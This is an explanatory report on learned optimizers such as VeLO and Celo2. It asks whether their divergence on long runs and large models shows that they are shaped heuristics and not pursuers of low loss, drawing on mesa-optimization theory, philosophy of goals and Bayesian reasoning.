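# Do the failures of learned optimizers show that they do not pursue low loss?

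## What learned optimizers are and how they are trained

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. Ordinary training uses a formula that people wrote, such as Adam, to work out how each of a model's weights should change at every step. A learned optimizer replaces that formula with a rule that was itself learned through training. Researchers hope these rules will train models faster, though Huang, Thérien and colleagues acknowledge in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) that hand-designed optimizers remain the dominant choice in practice. Because training selects a learned optimizer for reducing another model's error, one might describe the optimizer as pursuing low error. Learned optimizers have failed on tasks unlike those they were trained on, and some readers may take this as evidence that the description is wrong. Whether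 those readers are right depends first on what learned optimizers compute and how they come to compute it.

### From a fixed rule to a trained one

Training a neural network starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of data. Lower is better. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer in common use, moves every weight a little way against its slope:

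new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A person chooses the step size, also called the learning rate, and a fixed formula determines the rest. Adam uses the same form of update but replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. It then divides by the square root of a running average of their squares, which makes step sizes more even across weights.

A learned optimizer replaces the last term with a trainable function:

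new weights = old weights − U(gradient, other inputs; θ)

Here U is usually a small neural network with parameters θ (theta). SGD is the special case in which U multiplies the gradient by a single number. U updates the weights of a network called the target model. Most designs apply the same U separately to each weight of the target model, so that an optimizer trained on tiny networks can also run on huge ones.

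U need not be large. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe a widely used version that takes 39 numbers for each weight, passes them through two layers of four units, and has 197 parameters in all. PyLO's *Background*, the introduction to a software library of ready-made learned optimizers, lays out one step of such a system. The optimizer refreshes its running averages, builds a set of features from them, rescales the features and feeds them to the network. Two numbers come out for each weight, a direction d and a magnitude m, and the update is

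0.001 × d × exp(0.001 × m)

The constants keep the first steps small. An update can therefore move the weights in the wrong direction, by the wrong amount, or both.

### The two training loops

The parameters θ start out random, which makes the optimizer useless at first. Meta-training finds good values for θ using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains a fresh target model for N steps, where N is the training horizon, while θ stays fixed or nearly fixed. The outer loop scores the run and adjusts θ so that later runs should score better. This process repeats over a large collection of tasks, each with its own data, model and starting weights.

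The score goes by the name of meta-objective, and two versions are common. One is the average loss over the run,

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

where ℓₜ is the target model's loss at step t. The other is the final loss, ℓ_N alone. Moudgil and colleagues report that the average is the usual choice. It rewards early progress, since every high-loss step counts against the optimizer. The final loss puts no price on what happens along the way, so an optimizer that lets the loss rise for a thousand steps loses nothing if it ends lower. Other scores are possible, including loss on held-out data or, as Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, point out, final accuracy or any other measure of performance.

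How should the outer loop adjust θ? The standard tool of deep learning is backpropagation, which works backwards through a computation to find how much each parameter contributed to the result. Here the computation is an entire training run, and Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, showed why that causes trouble. They began with the simplest possible learned optimizer, SGD with a trainable step size α. Take a single weight w on a bowl-shaped loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. Each step multiplies the weight by (1 − αh), so the derivative of the loss after T steps with respect to α contains the factor

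(1 − αh)^(2T−1)

If αh is 2.1, the bracket is −1.1, and after 100 steps the size of the factor exceeds 170 million. Real networks have many weights and changing curvature, but the same product of many terms appears, and Metz and colleagues found the same exponential growth in practice.

The score can also change abruptly with θ. In one demonstration, researchers trained a two-layer network with Adam for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, holding all randomness fixed. The runs began alike but produced drastically different models. Cutting the run into short windows and backpropagating through each one limits exploding gradients but biases the gradient estimate. When the researchers started Adam near its best learning rate and tuned that rate using very short windows, it moved away from the optimum.

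Many groups therefore use evolution strategies. The method adds small random perturbations ε to θ, runs the inner loop with each perturbed copy, and moves θ towards the perturbations that scored well. With n perturbations of spread σ and a score J to be minimized, the estimated gradient is

(1 / nσ²) × [J(θ + ε₁)ε₁ + … + J(θ + εₙ)εₙ]

Evolution strategies do not differentiate through the training run, so they avoid exploding derivatives, and averaging over nearby values of θ smooths out the cliffs. They need more computation, however, because every sample requires its own run. A variant called persistent evolution strategies reduces this computation by adjusting θ after short segments, 50 steps long in Celo2, and carrying the half-trained target model and the accumulated perturbations from one segment into the next.

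Backpropagation and evolution strategies both move the learned optimizer's parameters, θ, towards values that produce good scores, regardless of why those values produce them. Neither method writes an instruction to lower the loss into θ.

### VeLO

The best-known learned optimizer, and the running example from here on, is VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer". Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, trained it at Google using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). The later Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. VeLO is old by the standards of the field, but it has had more scrutiny than most of its successors, and *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) still used it as a baseline.

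VeLO has two levels. The weights of a neural network come in blocks called tensors, typically one matrix or one list of offsets for each layer. For every tensor, VeLO runs a copy of an LSTM, a kind of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM generates the parameters of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the update for each weight in the tensor. The LSTM also sets a learning rate for the whole tensor, and the copies exchange a shared signal so that what happens in one layer can affect the updates in another. This design limits the heavier computation to once per tensor, so that only the tiny network has to run for each of the millions of weights.

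The inputs matter more than the architecture for the question of goals, because an optimizer can respond only to what reaches it. VeLO receives:

- the gradient of each weight, with running averages of it over three timescales;
- running averages of the squared gradient, both for single weights and summarized by row and column;
- the current values of the weights;
- the number of dimensions of each tensor;
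- the training loss, as running averages over ten timescales together with their lowest values so far;
- the fraction of the run completed, computed from the current step and the planned total.

Adam uses neither the loss nor the stage of the run. Metz and colleagues processed the loss so that the resulting features are near −1 while the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is diverging. They included it so that VeLO could learn, among other things, to detect a run that was going wrong. VeLO therefore has direct information about whether its updates are working, but this doesn't show whether it uses that information, or for what. Celo2's update network, by contrast, gets neither the loss nor the stage of the run, and depends on a person to set the step size.

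Because VeLO uses the fraction of the run completed as an input, the user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested two values of this number and found that the choice could determine whether VeLO reached a target loss in time. With the smaller number, VeLO converged faster but sometimes to a worse result. Metz and colleagues also found that VeLO had learned a schedule nobody programmed. Its updates grow quickly at the start of a run and shrink towards the end, and the loss often drops sharply just before the run finishes.

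The team generated meta-training tasks from several families, including image classifiers, autoencoders, small language models and other learned optimizers. They favoured tasks that ran quickly. Runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps for most of meta-training, and a last phase raised the maximum to 200,000. The team used evolution strategies on complete runs rather than segments, partly because this made it simple to score the optimizer on its final training loss.

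VeLO was trained to minimize the final loss rather than the average loss because this gave lower losses at the end of a run. It also means that VeLO's loss may plateau or even rise during part of a run. This looks odd but is not a sign of malfunction, since VeLO's training score counted only the loss at the last step.

"Final training loss" is a slightly idealized account of what meta-training rewarded. Losses on different tasks have different scales, so the tasks with the largest losses would dominate a simple average. Metz and colleagues instead rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging. They note that this gives up a well-defined meta-objective and can occasionally push θ in a direction that makes things worse. VeLO's meta-training therefore did not minimize any single quantity. It pushed towards low final loss on each task, with each task weighted by how often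 it came up.

### Optimized for low loss, or optimizing for it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. Their example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible caps for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not optimize for anything. They treat plants in much the same way, since evolution selected plants' responses for reproductive success and the plants only carry those responses out. Evolution shaped humans too, but on this account human brains also run goal-directed processes, which let humans do things evolution never selected for directly.

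VeLO was clearly optimized to produce low final loss. The open question is whether it also optimizes for low loss.

In this report, a learned optimizer is an update rule for training other models. Hubinger and colleagues use "learned optimization" differently, to mean any trained model that turns out to run an optimization process of its own, such as a game-playing network that has learned to plan ahead. They mention update rules for training other models under the heading of meta-optimization, but expressly exclude them from the subject of their paper. Their distinction also applies to VeLO, but VeLO's name does not settle which side it falls on.

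Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these search through possible weights. By that definition, the whole inner loop, with its loss function, gradients and repeated updates, is an optimizer even when U is plain SGD. This is not very informative, since it would hold for almost any update rule that worked. The dispute is over whether U itself, the trained rule, is directed at low loss or only supplies steps that lower the loss when someone puts it inside such a loop. Internal search is also not the only possible test, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

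A learned optimizer can be read in two ways. On one reading, it is a shaped heuristic, a rule that meta-training selected because its behaviour lowered loss, but that is not itself directed at lowering loss. On the other, it pursues a goal, which means that its behaviour is directed at an outcome and depends on whether it serves that outcome. A system can pursue a goal in this sense and still fail to reach it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of agents close to the second reading. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

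Suppose a software fault reversed the sign of every update VeLO made, so that each step meant to lower the loss raised it. The rise would show up in VeLO's loss inputs. If VeLO were pursuing low loss and could work out what had happened, it would reverse its outputs. If it were only a heuristic shaped by meta-training, it would keep producing the updates that used to work. But it might also shrink its steps, because meta-training had favoured smaller steps whenever the loss rose, and to an observer this could look like an attempt to repair the damage. A system that did pursue low loss might also fail, because it might be too limited to discover the fault.

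## What a failure can and cannot say about a goal

A fault that reversed VeLO's updates could defeat a heuristic and a limited pursuer of low loss alike. The argument from failure is an attempt to break this tie. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A system that pursued low loss would keep lowering the loss in new conditions.
2. In some new conditions, learned optimizers do not keep lowering the loss.
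3. So learned optimizers do not pursue low loss (from 1 and 2).
4. A rule that lowers the loss in familiar conditions without pursuing low loss is a shaped heuristic.
5. So learned optimizers are shaped heuristics (from 3 and 4).

The conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects them has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is documented, since researchers have reported runs that diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. Most of the dispute is over premise 1, which links pursuing low loss to achieving it. Premise 4 is also incomplete.

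### The evolutionary precedent

Biologists have argued over a similar question, which is whether organisms pursue fitness. Fitness measures how well an organism and its relatives reproduce, and natural selection favours traits that increase it. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) nevertheless argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". On their account, an organism's behaviour results from its present surroundings and from mechanisms that selection built in past generations, and selection cannot tailor that behaviour to the particular situation the organism is in.

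Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how that mechanism met the body's needs when salt was scarce, whereas someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Similarly, when VeLO makes a strange update, one can ask what in the network produced it and how that feature lowered the loss on the meta-training runs, rather than how the update serves low loss.

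This account also predicts failures. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions played no part in the selection that built today's adaptations. When organisms still behave adaptively, and not by luck, it is because the present resembles the past in the respects their design depends on. The same reasoning, applied to meta-training instead of selection, offers a simple explanation of why a learned optimizer would work on familiar runs and break on unfamiliar ones.

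Not all biologists accepted this picture. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who in 1988 explained the variety of animal social life as the result of one underlying rule, something like "maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", which produces different behavior in different circumstances. They answer that such explanations mistake the "goal" of evolution for a goal of the organisms it produced. People are tempted to do this because evolution involves feedback, which looks a little like goal-seeking. Anyone who infers from VeLO's training score that low loss is VeLO's goal makes the same mistake.

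However, the precedent supports the argument from failure less than it first appears to. Tooby and Cosmides think that some evolved mechanisms probably work by seeking immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. An optimizer could work this way too. One of VeLO's inputs is close to −1 while the loss is falling, and a rule that adjusted its updates to keep that input near −1 would be pursuing a goal, though not a low final loss. Premise 4 leaves out this possibility because it implies that any rule that doesn't pursue low loss has no goal.

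Low loss is also much easier to pursue than fitness, because it is easier to detect. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that any computational system could contain a goal like "maximize your fitness". Fitness depends on descendants whom an organism may never meet. The training loss, by contrast, is a single number, and VeLO receives a processed form of it throughout a run.

Finally, Tooby and Cosmides hold that even human planning, which is supposed to deal with novelty, relies on categories shaped by ancestral conditions. If so, a planner built by selection could also fail in an unfamiliar environment because it would misclassify what it found. This undercuts the assumption in premise 1 that a system with a real goal would succeed there.

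### Missing a goal while pursuing it

A machine that steers itself can miss its target even while it is correcting its course towards it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, describes a machine whose purpose is to hit a moving light, steering by the light's direction and strength. If the machine turns too far when the light moves, it ends up with a larger error on the other side, so it turns back even harder and overshoots again. The swings grow until it misses altogether. The paper compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient is asked to lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills even though the patient is trying to drink it.

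An optimizer can diverge in this way. In the earlier example of a single weight w on a bowl-shaped loss with its lowest point at w = 0, setting αh to 2.1 makes each update multiply w by −1.1. Starting from w = 1, the weight goes to −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.33. Each update points towards the bottom of the bowl but lands further up the other side. After ten steps the loss is almost seven times what it was. Halving the step size changes the multiplier to −0.05, and the weight then settles at the bottom almost at once. The divergence came from the size of the steps, and an observer who recorded only the rising loss could not have known that their direction was right.

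So premise 1 is false as it stands. But if we reject it altogether, so that no failure can count against a system having a goal, we could attribute any goal to anything. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure: what distinguishes a system that has a goal but never reaches it from a system that has no goal?

The problem was most awkward for theories that defined goals by patterns of behaviour. On these theories, a system is directed at an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Persistent behaviour compensates, within some range, for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. Both definitions depend on the system reaching the outcome. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected with the case of a cat crouching at a mousehole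 from which nothing emerges. The cat catches nothing, and its crouch is as consistent with hunting a bird as with hunting a mouse.

Tugby gives counterexamples to one natural repair, which is to infer the cat's goal from the fact that it would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agents has a similar form to this repair, since it asks how a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. In Tugby's first example, the cat is hunting mice, but its owner might have produced some salmon just as a mouse came out, and the cat would have dropped the hunt. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, although it wasn't crouching there to get cream. Similarly, a bird of prey might regularly wound its quarry without killing it because odd shadows throw off its aim. Both its actual and its hypothetical behaviour suggest that it aims to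 wound, even though it is trying to kill.

Adding "unless something gets in the way" does not help much. If an obstacle is whatever stops the system from reaching the outcome, the claim becomes "it would reach the outcome unless it didn't", which is true of any system. Someone who says that VeLO pursues low loss but met an obstacle must therefore describe the obstacle without mentioning the failure. For example, they could say that VeLO cannot handle planned runs longer than any in meta-training. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that VeLO will recover once the planned length is back within range.

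The best reply for a defender of the argument from failure is that a goal doesn't guarantee success but should make a difference somewhere, and whoever posits the goal should be able to say where. Tugby suggests that goals may be real properties of systems, and that facts about what a system would do may be symptoms of a goal rather than its definition. If so, no single test of behaviour has to settle whether a system has a goal, and a failure can still be evidence that it lacks one.

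### Which loss, and at which step

Behavior counts as a failure only relative to a goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors of mazes in which every door happens to be red. Researchers then move it to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent heads straight for the red objects, it fails at reaching doors but succeeds at reaching red things. It might also reach neither, and Hubinger and colleagues mention that it may simply fail to generalize. Of these outcomes, only heading straight for the red objects would be good evidence that the agent has a different goal.

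For a learned optimizer the matter turns on when the loss counts. Whether the score is the average loss up to step N or, as for VeLO, roughly ℓ_N alone, the loss at step N + 1 does not enter into it. Imagine two optimizers, scored on their final loss in runs of 1,000 steps:

| | Loss at step 1,000 | Loss at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer A | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Optimizer B | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Meta-training selects A, and would do so even if A's loss went to infinity at step 1,001. A learned optimizer may still do well after step 1,000, because whatever lowers the loss at that step may keep lowering it afterwards, but the score does not select for that.

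If meta-training did produce an optimizer with a goal, and that goal matched the score, the goal would be a low loss at step N, ℓ_N. The optimizer would not have failed at this goal if the loss rose at step N + 1. Near step N, it might even risk later instability to make ℓ_N slightly lower.

How strongly a high loss counts against a goal of low final loss depends on how the run went past its limit. VeLO takes the planned length of the run as an input, and its training did not reward low loss after the planned end. If a user plans 1,000 steps and continues to 1,200, a rise in loss after step 1,000 is therefore no evidence against that goal. If the user plans 500,000 steps and the loss is high at the end, the failure is much harder to dismiss. VeLO's meta-training covered only planned lengths from 200 to 200,000 steps, but "low loss at the end of the planned run" still has an obvious meaning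 at 500,000. A system that pursued that outcome would have failed at its own goal, though perhaps because it lacked the ability to achieve it.

A defender of the argument can also reply that this excuse supports it. If VeLO at most pursues low loss at the planned last step, on plans no longer than 200,000 steps, then it does not pursue low loss in the ordinary sense, which is what conclusion 3 states. A goal with so many conditions also starts to look like a description of the training runs. The reply is fair, but it rules out only the broad goal. A rule could still be directed at the narrow goal in the full sense, by detecting when its updates stop serving that goal and changing them.

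### Goals and abilities come as a pair

Failures are so easy to blame on lack of ability that one may wonder whether behaviour can ever show what a system's goal is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof does not depend on the agents being human.

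They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, and stands for what the agent is after. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which lists the action the agent takes in every state. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if

p(R) = π

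An observer sees an agent's policy π and wants to recover its reward function R. The theorem is that for every π and R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. So every goal is compatible with everything an agent does, given a suitable account of its abilities. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

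A toy optimizer makes this concrete. It has two states, "loss falling" and "loss rising", and two actions, "keep the step size" and "shrink it". Suppose that it keeps its step size in both states. At least four pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner | What the pair describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Outputs "keep" in both states, whatever the reward | A habit with no goal |
| 1 for keeping, 0 for shrinking | Picks the action with the highest reward | Skilled pursuit of an unchanged step size |
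| −1 for keeping, 0 for shrinking | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Pursuit of smaller steps, with the worst choice every time |
| 1 for keeping while the loss falls and for shrinking while it rises, otherwise 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward, but mistakes a rising loss for a falling one | Limited pursuit of low loss |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct the pairs in the top three rows for any policy, and call them degenerate. Someone who believes VeLO has goals would offer the pair in the bottom row. Success would be no easier to interpret than failure, because even if the optimizer did shrink its steps whenever the loss rose, its behavior could still be explained as a habit, with a reward of 0 for everything.

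Armstrong and Mindermann show why we cannot choose among the pairs by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do with competing explanations. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are close to this minimum, since a few short operations produce each of them from the policy. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner's choices leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which some favoured pair had a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the pairs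 people would find sensible are more complex than the degenerate ones.

This means that VeLO's failures alone cannot show what its goal is, or whether it has one. The question may still be answerable, since people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that a few modest ones may be enough. In the toy case, one might assume that a planner which can tell a rising loss from a falling one on short runs can also do so on long runs. That assumption rules out the bottom row if the optimizer shrank its steps on short runs but not on long ones.

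Researchers also have evidence about learned optimizers beyond their behaviour. They know what information reaches the network, can read all its parameters, and can rerun it from the same starting point with a single input changed. This evidence helps show what the planner can do, which narrows the set of plausible pairs of planner and goal.

### If optimizing means searching

Perhaps one should examine a system's internal structure instead of its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score well on an internal objective. They say that whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. Whether a learned rule is an optimizer would then depend on whether it searches in this way, however often it fails or succeeds.

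Inspection may already be enough to tell whether the smallest learned optimizers are optimizers by the search definition. Celo2's update network produces one update for each weight without generating and comparing several candidates, and its 197 parameters leave little room for a hidden form of search. It is therefore very probably not an optimizer in this sense, and that would be true even if it had never failed. VeLO is harder to judge because its LSTMs are larger and carry memory from step to step.

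Failures may still be relevant, because search may not be the only way to have a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in its own right, and it need only correct its course using the signal from the target. If that kind of correction is enough for having a goal, finding no search inside Celo2 does not settle whether it has one, and how it responds to error is relevant to that question.

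Behaviour can also be evidence of internal structure without being the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that does search to keep optimizing for its own objective fairly robustly when conditions change, since it computes its behaviour from that objective. This is a cautious version of premise 1, in which pursuing a goal makes continued success more likely but does not guarantee it. On this version, a failure does not prove that a system wasn't pursuing low loss. How strongly it counts against pursuit depends on how much more likely the failure was if the system was not pursuing low loss than if it was.

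### Weighing a failure

Probability theory has a standard way to answer such a question. Let H be the hypothesis that an optimizer is a shaped heuristic, and G the hypothesis that it pursues low loss with limited ability. After an observation E,

odds of H against G afterwards = odds before × P(E given H) / P(E given G)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because P(E given G) is undefined until someone specifies how able the pursuer is likely to be. The numbers below are therefore invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

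Suppose an optimizer diverges on a run much longer than any in its meta-training. A heuristic would very likely do this, say with probability 0.9, but a limited pursuer of low loss might too, say with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should now favour the heuristic by 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that the 0.6 should be 0, in which case a single divergence would rule out pursuit. Because pursuers can fail, the divergence is only weak evidence against it.

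The way the optimizer diverged is also evidence. Its loss was rising, the rise was visible in its inputs, and it did not shrink its steps. Suppose that, among runs that diverge, a heuristic behaves like this with probability 0.8 and a limited pursuer with probability 0.2. The pursuer's probability is lower because smaller steps are an obvious thing to try when updates overshoot, and they fixed the problem in the single-weight example. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying by the earlier 1.5 gives 6, so even odds become 6 to 1 in favour of the heuristic, a probability of about 86%.

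The same divergence can also count against the heuristic. If the steps did shrink as the loss rose, the second ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, and the combined odds for the heuristic are 3 to 8. How an optimizer fails is stronger evidence than the fact that it fails, because its behavior while diverging changes the odds by a factor of 4 in one direction or the other, while the divergence itself changes them by a factor of 1.5.

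The stronger inference depends on the pursuer having been able to use the loss signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the strike begins can alter the movement. If the frog jumps and the snake doesn't change course, that is no evidence that the snake wasn't after the frog. Similarly, a limited pursuer that couldn't use the loss would fail to shrink its steps about as often as a heuristic would, say with probability 0.8, so the ratio would fall from 4 to 1. If there is an even chance that the signal was usable, the pursuer's probability of failing to shrink its steps is 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8.

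| Behaviour during the divergence | P given heuristic | P given limited pursuit | Ratio | Odds for heuristic, including the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps do not shrink; signal usable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 to 1 |
| Steps do not shrink; even chance that signal was usable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Steps do not shrink; signal not usable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Steps shrink; signal usable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3 to 8 |

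A learned optimizer might not respond to a rising loss for several reasons. Celo2's update network has no loss input, so its failure to respond is no evidence about its goals. VeLO has the input, but on a strange run the values might be too far outside the meta-training range for the network to use. VeLO might also not respond in the middle of a run because its training rewarded only a low loss at the end, and a temporary rise can be worth accepting. A failure to respond is therefore most informative when the loss rises too late in the planned run to recover.

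The figures for the heuristic can also be challenged. Meta-training may have taught the optimizer to shrink its steps whenever the loss rises, because doing so helped on the training runs. If a heuristic trained this way fails to shrink its steps only 30% of the time, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.3 / 0.2, or 1.5. We therefore need to know how the optimizer responds to a rising loss on familiar runs to judge how strong the evidence is.

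The 0.2 for the pursuer should not be much lower either, because creatures with goals sometimes persist in what used to work. In a well-known experiment, an infant repeatedly finds a toy at place A, watches someone hide it at place B, and reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that infants who make this error still meet the paper's criteria for goal-directed behaviour, even though the error looks like a habit that continues despite plain evidence. They trace it to poor coordination among the infant's goals and movements.

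Ten divergences, each with a ratio of 1.5, would together give a ratio of about 58 to 1, but only if each divergence is independent of the others under both hypotheses. If all ten runs failed because they were longer than the meta-training horizon, then after the first failure both a heuristic and a limited pursuer would be nearly certain to fail the other nine, so those nine would add almost no evidence. A single run that recorded the loss inputs and the size of each step could shift the odds more than all ten.

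## Reported failures outside the conditions of meta-training

Reports of failing learned optimizers usually include a loss curve and a comparison with a hand-designed optimizer, but seldom the optimizer's loss inputs or step sizes during the failure. They do show which new conditions caused trouble and how serious it was. Several other conditions that were just as new caused no trouble.

### Two early cases

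Learned optimizers of the mid-2010s often failed after small changes to the task. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) tested an optimizer trained on a small network with one activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. It did badly on a similar network with a different activation function.

"Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize" (Wichrowska et al., 2017) describes an optimizer meta-trained on small mathematical problems, none involving neural networks, in runs that averaged about 13,000 steps. The optimizer then trained Inception V3 and ResNet V2, two large image classifiers, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, it did about as well as hand-designed optimizers tuned for these networks. After that, progress stopped and the loss rose again, approaching about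 6.5 on Inception V3. A classifier that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of about 6.9, so if the two figures are on the same scale, the network had lost most of what it had learned.

This is a clear example of premise 2 in the argument from failure, that learned optimizers do not keep lowering the loss in some new conditions. But it is weak evidence about goals, because the optimizer's inputs came from the gradients and its own step sizes, so it had no direct information that the loss was rising.

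In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) gave a later optimizer both the training loss and the loss on held-out data, and meta-trained it on about 6,000 tasks. They then used it to train small networks on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying layer width, batch size and the amount of data, and compared it with Adam at eight learning rates. When they varied width and batch size, the learned optimizer matched the best Adam run even somewhat outside its meta-training range. On CIFAR-10, it diverged as the tasks moved further outside that range.

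The same team also used the optimizer to train new copies of itself, a task unlike any in its meta-training. It kept pace with Adam for 10,000 steps, the length of its longest meta-training runs, and then diverged. So the new kind of task did not stop the optimizer from working, at least until the run was also longer than any in meta-training.

### VeLO's record and the bar for failure

VeLO's failures contrast with its strong results on tasks similar to those in its meta-training. Metz and colleagues compared it with Adam on 83 such tasks, all small, trying many learning rates for Adam and keeping the best. Adam needed more steps on every task to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000, and more than four times as many on about half of them.

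A wider set of 109 tasks included some in which VeLO trained other learned optimizers, and some in which evolution strategies supplied the gradients instead of backpropagation. VeLO did badly on several of these. At the fifth percentile of tasks, tuned Adam needed about 300 steps to match VeLO's result after 10,000. Yet VeLO's meta-training had included both kinds of task, and about 8% of its tasks used gradients from evolution strategies. VeLO's failures were therefore not limited to unfamiliar kinds of task.

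Metz and colleagues also repeated the self-training experiment. VeLO quickly diverged when they used it to train a new optimizer of VeLO's own design, but it made steady progress on the simpler design from 2020.

*VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up* counts as a failure any case in which VeLO does not perform comparably to a tuned baseline. The paper notes that this is a high bar, because VeLO was not tuned at all. The argument from failure uses a different standard. If VeLO lowers the loss by less than Adam does, it has failed by the paper's definition but has still lowered the loss. Premise 2 needs cases in which VeLO stopped lowering the loss or raised it.

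### Longer runs

For most of meta-training, VeLO's runs lasted no more than 20,000 steps. Metz and colleagues tested the version from this stage on five small models, with planned run lengths of up to 100,000 steps. It worked well on some, but on others the loss rose and fell in ways that suggested instability.

Two changes made VeLO more stable on long runs. The first combined the gradients from ten consecutive steps into a single update, so that a run of 100,000 steps needed only 10,000 updates, a length included in VeLO's meta-training. This also improved the results. The improvement fits the idea that VeLO could not handle long planned runs, although combining gradients also reduces their noise, which may also have helped. The second change was more meta-training, with runs of up to 200,000 steps. It removed the instability in these tests, and the released version of VeLO includes it.

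Even this version did worse relative to the baselines as the planned length approached 200,000 steps, and worse again beyond it. The most dramatic example was a graph network that learned to predict the energies of inorganic crystals from their atoms and the connections between them. With a plan of 46,000 steps, VeLO did better than the hand-tuned baseline did in 184,000. It kept its advantage up to about 150,000 steps. From 200,000 steps on, it did worse than the baseline, and its absolute performance also declined.

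VeLO's worse results on longer runs are stronger evidence that it does not pursue low loss than its underperformance against the baseline. An optimizer with 200,000 steps could repeat what it does in a run of 150,000 and then leave the weights alone, so a longer run never has to end at a higher loss. VeLO did not do this. But an optimizer that pursues low loss with limited ability might not have done it either, since it would first have to recognize that the planned run was unusually long. VeLO's network receives the fraction of the run completed, not the number of steps, so it would have to infer the length, for example from how slowly that fraction changed.

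The failures also began at run lengths within the official meta-training range. In the last phase of meta-training, a run was as likely to last between 200 and 400 steps as between 100,000 and 200,000. Only about 4% of the runs in that phase would have been longer than 150,000 steps.

Later learned optimizers have run for much longer than they did in meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues ran Celo2 for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its meta-training runs. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* reports that an optimizer meta-trained on runs of 160 steps ran for 250,000 steps, and the target models' weights stayed finite throughout.

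### Larger models

Metz and colleagues found that VeLO performed worse than the baselines, or deteriorated outright, on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Few of its meta-training tasks had involved models even 5% as large.

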